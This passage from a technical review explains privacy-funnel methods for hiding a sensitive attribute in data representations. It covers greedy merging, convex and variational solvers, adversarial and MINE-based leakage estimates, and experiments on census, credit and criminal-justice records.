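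### The 1994 census

Makhdoumi and colleagues tested the greedy algorithm on a sample of records from the 1994 US census. The sensitive attribute S combined age (seven bands) and income (above or below $50,000). The input X combined age, gender and education (four categories), giving 56 possible values.

Makhdoumi and colleagues ran two greedy algorithms. The first, the funnel algorithm, traces a low curve of leakage against retained input information. The second reverses the roles by merging the pair that removes the most information about X while keeping leakage above a chosen floor. It traces a high curve, close to what an information bottleneck with S as its relevant variable would produce. Encoders between the two curves can disclose the same amount about X but leak very different amounts about S. The researchers interpret this gap as the risk of carelessness, since a data holder who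 fixes only the amount of disclosure could end up anywhere in it.

Both algorithms can stop before reaching the optimum, so the true minimum leakage may lie below the low curve and the true maximum above the high one. The range of possible leakage is therefore at least as wide as the gap between the curves, but the gap does not show how close the low curve is to the true minimum.

Age also belongs to both S and X, which accounts for part of the gap. Every bit that Z carries about age is leakage by definition, so a high-leakage encoder only has to pass age through. A low-leakage encoder has to scramble age and pass on gender and education. Someone who knows S already knows the age, so they can learn at most 3 more bits about X, 1 from gender and 2 from the four education categories. Leakage is at least I(X;Z) − H(X|S), so any encoder that retains more than 3 bits about X must leak. The experiment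 would be a better test of leakage through inference if S had been income alone.

### Bigger mergers

A pairwise search is slow when X has many values. Ding and Sadeghi (2019), in *A Submodularity-based Agglomerative Clustering Algorithm for the Privacy Funnel*, used heart-disease records from the Hungarian Institute of Cardiology. S was age and sex, and X was sex and cholesterol level, which gave X 197 values. The 2014 algorithm merged these down to 90, one pair at a time, which took about 1.2 million pair evaluations.

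Ding and Sadeghi allow any set of values to merge in one step, which gives far too many sets to try them all. They show that the change in the weighted objective I(S;Z) − λ·I(X;Z) from merging a set is the difference of two submodular functions. A function of sets is submodular if adding an element to a large set increases the function by no more than adding the same element to a smaller set inside it. Existing algorithms can find a local optimum for such a difference in polynomial time.

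Their method converged in a few steps, and its trade-off curve was generally, though not uniformly, better than that of pairwise merging. The method still produces only deterministic encoders, and they left randomized ones to future work.

### Searching over randomized encoders

Three later solvers adjust the probabilities p(z|x) directly, so they can return randomized encoders.

Huang, El Gamal and El Gamal (2022), in *A Linearly Convergent Douglas-Rachford Splitting Solver for Markovian Information-Theoretic Optimization Problems*, split the objective into two parts, one using p(z|s) and the other using p(z|x). Their solver updates these distributions in turn and adds a penalty that grows when the two are inconsistent. They report that the solver finds every point that merging finds, and others.

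In *An Efficient Difference-of-Convex Solver for Privacy Funnel*, Huang and El Gamal (2024) write the weighted objective as one convex function minus another, which is possible because both mutual informations are convex in the encoder p(z|x). At each step, the solver replaces the subtracted function with its linear approximation at the current encoder, leaving a convex function that is easy to minimise. The loss never rises from one step to the next, but the method is only guaranteed to reach a stationary point, where the objective is locally flat.

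Their test table has three values of S and three equally likely values of X. The most likely value of S has probability 0.90, 0.82 or 0.55, depending on X. For each permitted size of Z, they ran the solver 2,560 times, combining 16 privacy weights, 16 values of a second parameter and 10 random starts, and kept the lowest leakage at each level of retained information. The solver reached the same points as merging and many more.

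Most of that advantage could come from comparing the solver with deterministic encoders that were not randomly mixed. Three values can be grouped in only five ways, so a deterministic encoder on this table can retain only 0, 0.918 or 1.585 bits. The best encoder that merges two values retains 0.918 bits and leaks 0.233, while releasing X retains 1.585 bits and leaks 0.655. Huang and El Gamal highlight a good point at about 1 bit retained and 0.3 bits leaked. Using the best merger 88 per cent of the time and releasing X otherwise does as well as the solver at this point, retaining 1 bit and leaking 0.285.

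Leakage is hard to minimise directly because its formula contains the logarithm of a sum over x. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *An Expectation-Maximization Relaxed Method for Privacy Funnel*, replace leakage with an upper bound that depends on a guess at p(x|s,z). The bound is exact when the guess is right, so the new problem has the same optimum as the original. Their solver alternates between updating the guess and updating the encoder, with a simple formula for almost every step.

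On the same three-by-three table, with 30 random starts for each R, it gave a smoother and more complete curve than the 2022 solver. Chen and colleagues then returned to the census attributes, using a finer table with 160 values for X and 10 for S. Leakage stayed close to zero over a wide range of R, and the 2022 solver did worse over part of it. They attribute the difference to the 2022 solver's penalty, which has to grow with the number of values of X and Z and becomes numerically unstable on large tables.

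The near-zero leakage is harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues added 0.001 to each entry of the distributions and rescaled them before solving. If the entries were the 1,600 joint probabilities of S and X, the additions would total 1.6, while the original probabilities total 1. The table would then show a much weaker link between S and X than the records do, which would make S easier to hide. If the entries were conditional probabilities of S for each X, the change would be slight.

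### Changing the problem to make it tractable

Another approach is to solve an approximation of the funnel. In *SDP Methods for Sensitivity-Constrained Privacy Funnel and Information Bottleneck Problems*, Bu, Wang and Wornell replace mutual information with chi-squared information, its second-order approximation. This turns the problem into a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem that standard software solves to a global optimum.

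The solution is optimal for the approximate problem, and the approximation is good only when the variables are weakly dependent. In the two-bit example, the approximate leakage, which is half the chi-squared information between S and Y, is 0.32 nats, while the true leakage is 0.368. After the holder flips the label with probability 0.2, the approximate leakage is 0.115 and the true leakage is 0.120. The relaxation can also return encoders with negative probabilities. Bu and colleagues set these to zero and found little loss in quality on random tables with 18 values of X and three each for the sensitive attribute and the target.

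Bu and colleagues also applied the method to COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records, with race as the sensitive attribute and reoffending as the task label. Here the constraint limited what Z reveals about race among people with the same label, which is a fairness condition rather than a funnel. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a predictor against a second model trained to recover race, appeared to do better. Bu and colleagues explain that it used all the available variables, while their method used only the discrete ones, so the test is weak evidence about which optimisation method is better.

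Zarrabian and Sadeghi (2024), in *An Algorithm for Enhancing Privacy-Utility Tradeoff in the Privacy Funnel*, change the privacy measure instead. They limit the leakage from each output separately, whereas the funnel limits the average over all outputs, so an encoder that meets their limit also meets the funnel's. On 100 random tables with four values of S and seven of X, their heuristic retained more information at the same limit than the best earlier methods, one of which merged subsets of values.

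When only average leakage matters, the stricter limit on each output unnecessarily reduces the information conveyed about the label. Suppose the encoder sees only Y and the limit is 0.148 bits. Under the funnel, erasing conveys 0.278 bits about the label at that leakage. The limit on each output rules out erasing, because each label that isn't erased reveals 0.531 bits about S. The best remaining encoder flips the label with probability 0.22 and conveys 0.236 bits.

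### Comparing with a known optimum

Most of these tests compare one solver with another, so even the best curve in a plot may lie above the true one. At zero leakage, solvers can be checked against an exact answer. *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation* (Rassouli and Gündüz, 2017) computes the most information about X that a representation independent of S can retain.

The distributions over X that leave the probabilities of S unchanged form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. Rassouli and Gündüz show that an optimal encoder needs only the distributions at the corners. Their method lists these, then uses a linear program to find how often each should occur so that their weighted average equals the known distribution of X.

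In one example, X has four values with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and S has two values. One value of S has probability 0.3, 0.8, 0.5 or 0.4, depending on X. The entropy of X is 1.75 bits, and the optimal encoder with zero leakage retains 0.906 bits. This encoder has three outputs and chooses among them at random for the two most probable values of X.

Among deterministic encoders, only a constant one has zero leakage on this table, but merging values comes very close. With R = 0.9, the greedy algorithm merges the two most common values, retains 1.061 bits and leaks 0.002. With R = 0.8, it also merges the other two, retains 0.811 bits and leaks 0.00015. The 2014 algorithm is therefore good enough here if the holder can tolerate a leakage of a few thousandths of a bit, but in the two-bit example it leaked 0.4 bits more than necessary at R = 0.6. How far merging falls short of the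 optimum depends on the table, so a good result on one table does not imply a good result on another.

The exact method soon becomes impractical because the number of corners can be as large as the number of ways to choose a basic set of X-values, which has as many members as S has values. Chen and colleagues' census table has 160 X-values and 10 S-values, so there are about two quadrillion possible sets.

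A table counted from records contains sampling error, but a solver treats it as exact. Chen and colleagues' other data set covers 299 heart-failure patients, with sex and death as S and four yes-or-no health indicators as X, so the table has 64 cells. Even if S and X were unrelated, releasing X would appear to leak about 0.1 bits by chance. Because of the same sampling error, an encoder with zero leakage on the counted table will usually leak some information about S for new patients.

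This problem is severe for images and text. A handwritten digit in the MNIST data set has 784 pixels, so even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images. Almost all of the 60,000 training images would be different, so the counted table would have about one entry per image, and each image would appear to determine its label with certainty. A solver could still group the training images, but its encoder would have no rule for a new one. For MNIST, Huang and El Gamal train neural networks instead of using a table, replacing the unknown probabilities with learned approximations.

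## How the objective becomes a training loss for neural encoders

A neural encoder is a single function with adjustable parameters, so unlike a table, it can encode an input that never occurred in the training data. In the usual design, the network takes x and outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian, from which the encoder draws Z. The designer therefore knows p(z|x) exactly for every x. But the mutual informations in the objective also depend on unknown distributions.

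### Why the three terms have no computable formula

I(X;Z) is the average of log[p(z|x)/p(z)]. The denominator p(z) is the average of p(z|x) over the whole population of inputs, but the holder has only a sample. Even if the sample stood in for the population, p(z) would be a mixture with one Gaussian for each record, and the average logarithm of such a mixture has no closed form. A numerical estimate would also go out of date with each of the thousands of parameter updates during training.

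I(X;Z|S) depends on p(x|z,s), the probability of each input given the representation and the sensitive attribute. Computing this requires p(x|s), which for face images with sex as S means, for example, the probability of every possible photograph of a woman. I(Y;Z|S) depends on p(y|z,s), which also requires averaging over all inputs.

Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2020), in *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness*, replace each unknown distribution p with a simpler distribution q that a computer can evaluate. The resulting error is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative, so the designer knows whether the result, called a variational bound, lies above or below the true value.

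### Retained input information, bounded from above

For I(X;Z), the replacement is a fixed distribution q(z), called the prior. It is usually a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1 in each coordinate. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ average over x of KL(p(z|x) ‖ q(z)).

Atashin and colleagues write out the excess, which is exactly KL(p(z) ‖ q(z)). The bound is therefore exact when the encoder's outputs, pooled over everyone, follow the prior. For a Gaussian encoder with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ in coordinate i, the divergence in natural units is

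KL(p(z|x) ‖ q(z)) = ½ Σᵢ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²).

The excess can be large. Suppose X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the encoder outputs a single Gaussian number Z with mean +2 or −2, depending on X, and standard deviation 0.5. The two Gaussians hardly overlap, so Z reveals almost exactly 1 bit. The formula gives 2.32 nats, or 3.34 bits, more than three times the information in X. With means of ±0.9 and a variance of 0.19, the bound falls to 1.20 bits, while Z still carries a little over 0.9 bits. Training lowers the bound partly by this kind of rescaling, which moves the pooled outputs closer to the prior but removes little information.

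The bound is exact when the prior equals the encoder's own pooled output distribution, but Atashin and colleagues warn that using this prior can lead to overfitting. They keep the Gaussian prior and train a classifier to distinguish the encoder's outputs from random draws from the prior. If the classifier assigns probability D to a value z being an encoder output, D/(1 − D) estimates p(z)/q(z). They also train the encoder to make the two kinds of sample harder to distinguish, which tightens the bound.

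### Two lower bounds from decoders

The objective rewards I(X;Z|S), so it needs a lower bound. A decoder q(x|z,s) is a network that takes the representation and the sensitive attribute and assigns probabilities to possible inputs. For any decoder,

I(X;Z|S) ≥ average of log q(x|z,s) + H(X|S).

The shortfall is the average KL divergence between the true p(x|z,s) and the decoder's q(x|z,s), so a better decoder gives a tighter bound. H(X|S) depends only on the data, so the training loss can leave it out. The remaining term is a reconstruction error. For a categorical feature such as occupation, −log q is the cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers. For a numerical feature with a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance, −log q is the squared error multiplied by a constant, plus another constant.

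The same argument with a label predictor q(y|z,s) in place of the decoder gives

I(Y;Z|S) ≥ average of log q(y|z,s) + H(Y|S).

In the two-bit example, H(Y|S) is 0.469 bits. If Z = Y and the predictor assigns probability 1 to the correct label, the bound equals the true value, 0.469 bits. A partly trained predictor that assigns probability 0.9 to the correct label has a cross-entropy of 0.152 bits, so the bound drops to 0.317 bits even though the representation is the same.

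### Assembling the loss

The most general objective that these bounds serve is the conditional privacy funnel with side information, where the side information is the task label. De Freitas and Geiger (2025), in *Trustworthy Representation Learning via Information Funnels and Bottlenecks*, the journal version of *FUNCK*, present it for data in which all or only some of the records have labels. It minimises

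I(S;Z) − γ·I(X;Z|S) − β·I(Y;Z|S).

None of the bounds so far covers the first term, the leakage. The leakage identity removes it, because I(S;Z) equals I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|S). With α = γ + 1, the objective becomes

I(X;Z) − α·I(X;Z|S) − β·I(Y;Z|S).

Putting in the upper bound for the first term and the lower bounds for the two terms with minus signs gives the training loss for one record:

KL(p(z|x) ‖ q(z)) − α·log q(x|z,s) − β·log q(y|z,s).

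Averaged over the data and ignoring constants, this loss is an upper bound on the true objective. The sensitive attribute S enters only as an input to the decoder and the predictor, so the loss does not include a classifier for S.

The identity requires the Markov chain S–X–Z, so this loss leaves out part of the leakage if the encoder also takes S as an input. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out that the encoders in two earlier variational methods, the variational fair autoencoder and the privacy-preserving variational autoencoder, take S as an input.

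The same bounds give a ceiling on the leakage itself:

I(S;Z) ≤ KL term + reconstruction error − H(X|S).

The two-bit example shows how close this ceiling is to the actual leakage when Z is a single bit and the prior is a fair coin. For Z = Y, the KL term is 1 bit and the reconstruction error is zero, because Y and S together determine the record. The ceiling is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, which equals the leakage. For Z = N, both terms have the same values, so the ceiling is also 0.531 bits, but N leaks nothing. The ceiling is too high because a fair coin is a poor prior for N, which equals 1 with probability 0.1. With a prior that matches this probability, the KL term falls to 0.469 bits and the ceiling falls to zero.

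With the fair-coin prior, the loss is therefore the same whether the representation leaks half a bit or nothing. A continuous Z gives an encoder more ways to match the prior, but a Gaussian encoder can use only some of them. Machado de Freitas and Geiger caution that it is unclear how far statements about the exact objective carry over to the bound. They cite earlier work in which systems trained with different bounds on equivalent objectives behaved quite differently.

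H(X|S) is unknown for real data, so the data holder cannot convert the final loss into a number of bits leaked. With fixed loss weights, a lower loss means a lower upper bound on the objective, but better reconstruction alone can produce that decrease.

### One training step

Take a representation with one coordinate, α = 4 and β = 16. For one record, a training step goes as follows.

1. The encoder network reads x and outputs a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5.
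2. The computer draws a number ε from a standard Gaussian, say −0.4, and sets z = 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.6.
3. The KL formula gives ½(0.64 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 0.638 natural units.
4. The decoder reads z and s and gives the record's true features a probability of 0.8, for a reconstruction error of 0.223.
5. The predictor reads z and s and gives the true label a probability of 0.6, for a prediction error of 0.511.
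6. The loss is 0.638 + 4 × 0.223 + 16 × 0.511 = 9.70.
7. The computer works out how a small change in each network parameter would change the loss, averages these gradients over a batch of records, and moves all three networks' parameters a little in the direction that lowers it.

The second step uses the reparameterisation trick. If the computer drew z directly from the Gaussian, it could not calculate how z depends on the mean and the standard deviation, so the prediction and reconstruction errors could not influence the encoder. Writing z = μ + σε moves the randomness into ε, which does not depend on any parameter. A small increase in the mean then raises z by the same amount, and a small increase in the standard deviation changes z by ε times that increase, where ε = −0.4 in this example.

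The KL term pulls the mean towards 0 and the standard deviation towards 1, which would make the output distribution the same for every input. The reconstruction and prediction errors instead push towards small standard deviations and means that differ between inputs. The weights set the balance between these terms, and in this example the label accounts for 84 per cent of the loss.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues note that this procedure requires little new code. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data, already has the same encoder, prior and reconstruction error. For the version without a task label, the only change is to give the decoder S as an additional input. Their networks had one hidden layer of 100 units for tabular data and a two-dimensional Z. Machado de Freitas and Geiger used one random draw per record, batches of at most 256 records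 and up to 200 passes through the data. They varied both weights from 1 to 1,024 by factors of four.

Training can also use records without a task label. Machado de Freitas and Geiger set β to zero for these records, so they contribute only the KL and reconstruction terms. When unlabelled records outnumber labelled ones in a batch, the loss on the labelled ones gets a proportionally larger weight.

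The encoder has to keep adding noise after training. Zheng and Li (2022), who propose *InfoCensor* to hide attributes in representations that a client sends to a server, criticise two earlier defences for releasing deterministic representations. Without noise, the encoder is deterministic, and I(X;Z) can be infinite for continuous inputs. A data holder who releases the mean μ(x) for slightly better predictions is releasing a different representation from the one used to compute the loss. Releasing many draws of Z for the same person has a similar effect, because the recipient can average them to approximate the mean.

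Like the two-term funnel, the underlying constrained problems are not convex, so gradient descent on this loss may stop at a poor solution. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues add that even the best solution for a given weight may not be the best for any fixed level of usefulness. The Gaussian form also rules out other encoders, so they suggest using more flexible distributions.

### A family of objectives with two weights

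Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues proposed two objectives, the conditional privacy funnel for data with no fixed task and the conditional fairness bottleneck for data with a known task. Machado de Freitas and Geiger showed that these two objectives and their own differ only in α and β. The three-term objective, originally called the bottleneck with side information, is closely related, but its label predictor does not receive S.

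| Objective | α (reconstruction) | β (task label) | Inputs to the label predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional privacy funnel | at least 1 | 0 | no predictor |
| Conditional fairness bottleneck | 0 | at least 1 | Z and S |
| Conditional privacy funnel with side information | at least 1 | at least 0 | Z and S |
| Bottleneck with side information | from 0 to just under 1 | at least 0 | Z only |

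In the weighted form of the two-term funnel, I(X;Z) − c·I(S;Z), the conditional privacy funnel corresponds to a privacy weight c = α/(α − 1). The conditional version therefore never reaches the range c ≤ 1, where releasing X itself is optimal. But c gets very close to 1 as α grows, falling from 2 at α = 2 to 1.001 at α = 1,024, so a large α puts almost no extra penalty on leakage.

At the other end, with α = 1 and no task term, the objective equals the leakage. Every representation with zero leakage is then equally good, including a constant. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues trained with this weight on images of handwritten digits in red, green or blue, with colour as the sensitive attribute. The resulting representation was informative about the images, and a two-dimensional map of it no longer grouped the digits by colour. A constant would have scored as well on the exact objective, so the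 bounds and the training procedure must have led to the informative representation.

The conditional fairness bottleneck minimises I(S;Z) + I(X;Z|S,Y) while keeping I(Y;Z|S) above a set level. The second term is the information Z contains about the input beyond the label and the sensitive attribute. Since Z depends on the label only through X, I(X;Z|S) equals I(Y;Z|S) + I(X;Z|S,Y), and the two penalised terms add up to I(X;Z) − I(Y;Z|S). With weight λ on the constraint, the objective becomes I(X;Z) − (λ + 1)·I(Y;Z|S). It has no reconstruction term, so the loss needs no decoder for X.

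The bottleneck with side information minimises I(X;Z) + γ·I(S;Z) − λ·I(Y;Z). Replacing the leakage by the identity and dividing by 1 + γ gives α = γ/(1 + γ) and β = λ/(1 + γ). The objective is meant to compress X, but its neural loss includes a decoder that rewards reconstructing X. With exact mutual informations there is no conflict, because the reward for each bit is always smaller than its penalty in I(X;Z). With bounds, the reward and the penalty no longer measure the same quantity. Machado de Freitas and Geiger blame the decoder for the detailed copies of the input that their versions of this objective retained.

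### Giving S to the decoder

In the coloured-digit example, a decoder that receives only Z can reconstruct a red 7 only if Z contains the colour. If the decoder also receives the colour, Z needs to contain only the digit's shape and position. Any information about colour in Z would add to the KL term without reducing the reconstruction error, so the encoder lowers the loss by leaving it out.

This incentive weakens as α grows. Removing one bit of information about S lowers the KL term by at most about 0.69 nats if the code is efficient. At α = 1,024, reducing the reconstruction error by 0.0007 nats per record would lower the loss by the same amount. If mixing S into Z makes inputs even slightly easier to reconstruct, the loss therefore gives the encoder little incentive to separate the two. Machado de Freitas and Geiger call it debatable whether conditioning the decoder on S is enough to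 make Z independent of S, since training would have to discard information that is merely unnecessary.

Recipients often lack S, in which case the conditional terms can reward information they cannot use. In the two-bit example, N and "Y or a blank" each provide 0.469 bits about the label to someone who knows S. They also retain equal amounts of information about X and leak nothing, so they score equally on every objective in the first three rows of the table, even though N is useless to a recipient without S.

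Machado de Freitas and Geiger give a general argument for this. Suppose a designer minimises leakage subject to a limit on the remaining uncertainty about the label. This uncertainty is H(Y|Z,S) if the predictor has both Z and S, which is never greater than H(Y|Z), the uncertainty if it has Z alone. Every encoder that meets the limit without S therefore also meets it with S, so conditioning on S allows leakage at least as low. Some encoders meet the limit only with S. In the two-bit example with a limit of zero, N meets the limit with no leakage when the predictor has S, while a predictor with Z alone needs a representation that leaks at least 0.531 bits.

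If recipients will not have S, a designer can train the label predictor on Z alone, as in the bottleneck with side information, and accept the higher leakage. Machado de Freitas and Geiger instead kept the conditional predictor and replaced S with ½ for everyone at prediction time. Recipients then don't need S, but the predictor was trained only on S values of 0 and 1, so the loss does not determine its output at ½.

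### Training against an adversary

A second approach puts leakage into the loss directly. The designer trains an adversary, a classifier q(s|z) that predicts S from the representation, and trains the encoder to make that prediction fail. The designer alternates between updating the encoder and the adversary, each against the other's latest version. Here too the encoder's loss includes an error on the task label, because otherwise the simplest way to defeat the adversary would be to output a constant Z.

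The adversary's cross-entropy gives a bound on leakage:

I(S;Z) ≥ H(S) − cross-entropy of the adversary.

The shortfall is the average KL divergence between the true p(s|z) and the adversary's prediction. The argument is the same as for the decoders, but here it gives a lower bound on a quantity the designer wants to make small. Suppose S is a fair bit, so H(S) is 1 bit, and the adversary reaches a cross-entropy of 0.95 bits. This shows only that leakage is at least 0.05 bits. If a stronger attacker later reaches 0.70 bits on the same representation, leakage is at least 0.30 bits, and it may be higher still.

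An adversary who is always 63 per cent confident, and right that often, has a cross-entropy of 0.95 bits. At 81 per cent, the cross-entropy is 0.70 bits. Both figures have to be measured on people outside the classifier's training data, because a classifier that has memorised its training examples will have a far lower cross-entropy on them than on anyone else.

Zheng and Li prove that for a fair bit S, with leakage I in bits, no attacker can guess S correctly with probability above ½(1 + √(1 − (1 − I)²)). At a leakage of 0.05 bits, the limit is 66 per cent. The theorem requires I to be the true leakage or an upper bound on it. A holder who used the first adversary's estimate of 0.05 bits would promise that no attacker could exceed 66 per cent accuracy, but the stronger attacker reaches 81 per cent.

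An encoder can minimise a lower bound on leakage either by removing information about S or by rearranging it so that this particular adversary, with its limited size and training time, cannot find it. The loss does not distinguish between the two. The decoder loss is an upper bound on the true objective, but it includes an unknown constant, so the holder cannot use it to calculate the leakage.

*Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) distinguishes two ways to train the encoder against the adversary. The first raises the adversary's loss. This can go wrong for a binary S, because the loss is highest when the adversary is confidently mistaken about everyone, and a representation that causes this reveals S completely to anyone who reverses the guesses. The second raises the entropy of the adversary's predictions, so that they approach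 equal probabilities for all values of S. If S is a fair bit and the adversary predicts 50 per cent for everyone, its cross-entropy is 1 bit and the lower bound on leakage is zero. That bound holds for any representation, so it doesn't show that leakage is low.

Klein and Nabi address sensitive attributes with many values, such as a person's identity. One of their tests uses images from 100 classes in 20 groups of five related classes, with the group as the task label and the class as the sensitive attribute. If a representation reliably reveals the group, an attacker can guess the class correctly at least one time in five, so no useful encoder can make the adversary assign a probability of 0.01 to each of the 100 classes. An encoder can also easily raise the entropy of the adversary's prediction by spreading probability over classes that look nothing like the image, while the adversary still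 separates the similar ones.

Klein and Nabi's alternative, focal entropy, splits the classes for each input into a few similar ones and the rest, and sets a different target for each set. They describe dividing probability equally between the two sets, but with five similar classes out of 100, their formula assigns 0.19 to each similar class and about 0.0005 to each of the others, which gives the similar set 95 per cent. In training, they use a simpler loss that evens out the probabilities within each set separately. Both versions mostly train the encoder to produce the confusions that are hardest to create.

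The full system has one encoder and four classifiers. The encoder splits its output into a target part and a residual part. Two ordinary classifiers learn to predict the task label from the target part and the sensitive attribute from the residual part. Two adversaries learn to predict the sensitive attribute from the target part and the task label from the residual part, and the encoder trains to raise the entropy of their predictions. The encoder can put sensitive information in the residual part, which the holder discards after training, releasing only the target part. Klein and Nabi chose the loss weights by a search that prioritized privacy over usefulness.

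Klein and Nabi state that no method can guarantee privacy against every unseen attacker. They measure privacy by training new classifiers, or probes, after the encoder is fixed. One probe had about twice the capacity of the adversary used in training, which tests whether a somewhat stronger attacker does better but still gives only a lower bound on leakage. They also note that in practice, with earlier adversarial methods, the adversary and the task predictor learn at different speeds, and the representation ends up less private than it could be.

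### Estimating leakage with a network

The third approach trains a network to estimate the mutual information itself. The best-known estimator is MINE, short for mutual information neural estimation. Its network T takes a pair (s,z) and returns a score. It sees real pairs, in which s and z belong to the same person, and shuffled pairs, which combine one person's s with another person's z. For any T,

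I(S;Z) ≥ average of T over real pairs − ln(average of e^T over shuffled pairs),

in natural units. Training raises the right-hand side. It reaches the true value when T equals the logarithm of how much more often a pair occurs among the real pairs than among the shuffled ones.

This is another lower bound. In the two-bit example with Z = Y, S and Z match in 90 per cent of real pairs and 50 per cent of shuffled ones. The ideal score is ln 1.8 for a match and ln 0.2 for a mismatch, and the formula then gives the exact leakage, 0.368 natural units or 0.531 bits. A half-trained network that scores every match 1 and every mismatch 0 gives 0.404 bits, which underestimates the leakage by almost a quarter.

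If the encoder trains to reduce the estimate while T trains to raise it, they compete as in adversarial training, and the encoder can again succeed by exploiting the estimator's weaknesses. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues avoid this by using MINE only to measure leakage after training. Their estimator had two hidden layers of 100 units and trained for 50,000 steps, with a correction for the bias that comes from estimating the logarithm of an average from small batches. They averaged the result over the last 100 steps. The inequality above holds for exact averages, so an estimate from a finite sample can also exceed the true leakage. A low MINE estimate is good evidence of low leakage only to the extent that the network had enough capacity and data.

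Zheng and Li estimate leakage without training a second network, so that the estimate does not depend on how well that network trains. Since p(z|x) is a known Gaussian for each record, they approximate p(z|s) by averaging the Gaussians of the records in the batch that share the value s, and p(z) by averaging over the whole batch. They estimate leakage as the average KL divergence between the two mixtures. That divergence has no exact formula, but the divergence between two single Gaussians does. They therefore pair up the Gaussians in the two mixtures, add up the divergences with suitable weights, and adjust the weights for a few rounds to make the total as small as possible.

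The total is an upper bound on the divergence between the two mixtures, but the mixtures describe only the people in the batch, so it does not bound leakage in the population. The approximation is worst when S has many values. In one of Zheng and Li's data sets, S is the identity of 22 Twitter users, so a batch of 128 records contains fewer than six per user on average, while Z has 64 or 128 coordinates. If the Gaussians are narrow, those around one user's records will hardly overlap with those around anyone else's, and the estimate will be close to its maximum even if the users' true distributions overlap. For that data set, they add I(X;Z) to the loss with a weight of 0.001, because it is an upper bound on leakage under the Markov chain and is easier to estimate from a batch. They leave it out when S has few values, because it penalises all the information in Z, including what the task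 needs.

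## Training experiments on census, credit and criminal-justice records

Records about people are a natural first test for these losses because the tables list attributes such as sex and race next to outcomes such as income or reoffending. The tables are also simple enough for small networks to handle.

### The first comparisons

In 2020, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues tested their two conditional objectives on two datasets, Adult and COMPAS. Adult has 45,222 records from the 1994 US census. The sensitive attribute was sex, and the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. COMPAS has 6,172 records of criminal defendants. The sensitive attribute was whether the defendant was African American, and the task was to predict reoffending within two years.

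On the Adult census dataset, the conditional privacy funnel was trained with weights from 1 to 50. A random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees, then guessed each person's sex from the representation with 60 to 64 per cent accuracy. The same kind of attacker reached 79 to 95 per cent on representations from two older methods, the privacy-preserving and fair variational autoencoders. The MINE estimates of leakage were 0.01 to 0.08 bits for the conditional funnel and 0.28 to 0.63 bits for the older methods.

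The forest's accuracy of 64 per cent doesn't show that Z contains no information about sex. About 67 per cent of the people were men, so an attacker who ignored Z and always answered "male" would have done better than the forest, which was probably fitting noise. The MINE estimate of 0.08 bits is more informative, but under Fano's inequality, that much leakage could still let an attacker be right about 73 per cent of the time. MINE can also greatly underestimate leakage. At one setting of the fair autoencoder, the forest was right 95 per cent of the time, which requires at least 0.63 bits of leakage by the same inequality, but the MINE estimates for that method never exceeded 0.44 bits.

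Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues attribute the older methods' leakage to their encoders, which take S as an input. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of encoder as well as two kinds of loss. It uses a single random seed and a two-dimensional Z. The choice of seed is unlikely to explain a 15-point gap in attacker accuracy, but it could explain many of the paper's smaller differences.

### One design for every objective

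Machado de Freitas and Geiger ran a much larger comparison in *FUNCK* (2022), an earlier version of their 2025 journal article. The numbers here come from the 2022 version. They trained more than 6,000 models, using five random seeds and similar networks for every objective, so that differences in the results would reflect the objectives more than the engineering.

The experiments reuse Adult and COMPAS and add two tables, Dutch and Credit. Dutch comes from the 2001 census of the Netherlands. In its standard form, it has 60,420 records, the sensitive attribute is sex, and the task is to predict whether someone has a prestigious occupation. Credit covers borrowers and whether they repay. The label and the sensitive attribute are binary in all four tables.

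The encoder and decoder were ordinary feed-forward networks, and the label predictor was a single logistic layer. The weights on reconstruction and on the task label each took six values between 1 and 1,024. The conditional privacy funnel has no label term and the conditional fairness bottleneck has no reconstruction term, so each had six settings. The conditional privacy funnel with side information has both terms, so it had 36 settings. Comparing only the best points favours this last objective, because more settings give it more chances to produce a good one.

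Machado de Freitas and Geiger also built their own version of the bottleneck with side information, using the same approximations as in their other models. Their results for it provide little evidence about the earlier neural version because that version used a different bound.

After training, they fixed each encoder and measured three things about the representations of the test records:

- how well a probe could predict the task label
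- how well a probe could predict the sensitive attribute
- how well a regression could recover one numerical feature of the original record, which they call fidelity

They ran each measurement with a linear model, such as logistic regression, and with a random forest of 100 trees, which can detect patterns in Z that a linear model cannot. They evaluated each probe with five-fold cross-validation on the test representations and took the median. As a baseline, they ran the same probes on the original records with S removed.

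They also measured discrimination, the gap between the two groups in how often a label classifier predicts 1. In the two-bit example, a classifier that reads Y perfectly has a discrimination of 0.8. Discrimination is hard to interpret without accuracy. For example, one method in the 2020 comparison produced a COMPAS representation on which logistic regression had zero discrimination but only 54 per cent accuracy, little better than a coin toss.

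### Why the funnels leaked more

On Credit, the probes predicted S least well from representations learned by methods built for fair classification. The conditional privacy funnel and its relatives leaked more. Machado de Freitas and Geiger say this is surprising only because of the word "privacy" in the names. They explain that a funnel rewards the encoder for keeping information about the input, which contains many clues to S.

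At a reconstruction weight of 16, revealing a binary S completely lowers the exact objective if it lets the encoder keep more than a fifteenth of a bit of further information about X. At a weight of 1,024, the threshold is about a thousandth of a bit. Four of the six weights are 16 or higher, so training put almost no pressure on most of the funnel models to hide S whenever hiding it made reconstruction harder.

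The conditional fairness bottleneck can weight information about its label as heavily as the privacy funnel weights information about the whole record, but its reward cannot exceed H(Y|S), which is at most one bit for a binary label. Once Z has supplied that much information about the label, anything more it keeps about X only adds to the penalty. The funnel's reward keeps growing until Z has captured everything about the record that S does not determine, which is many bits for a record with a dozen columns.

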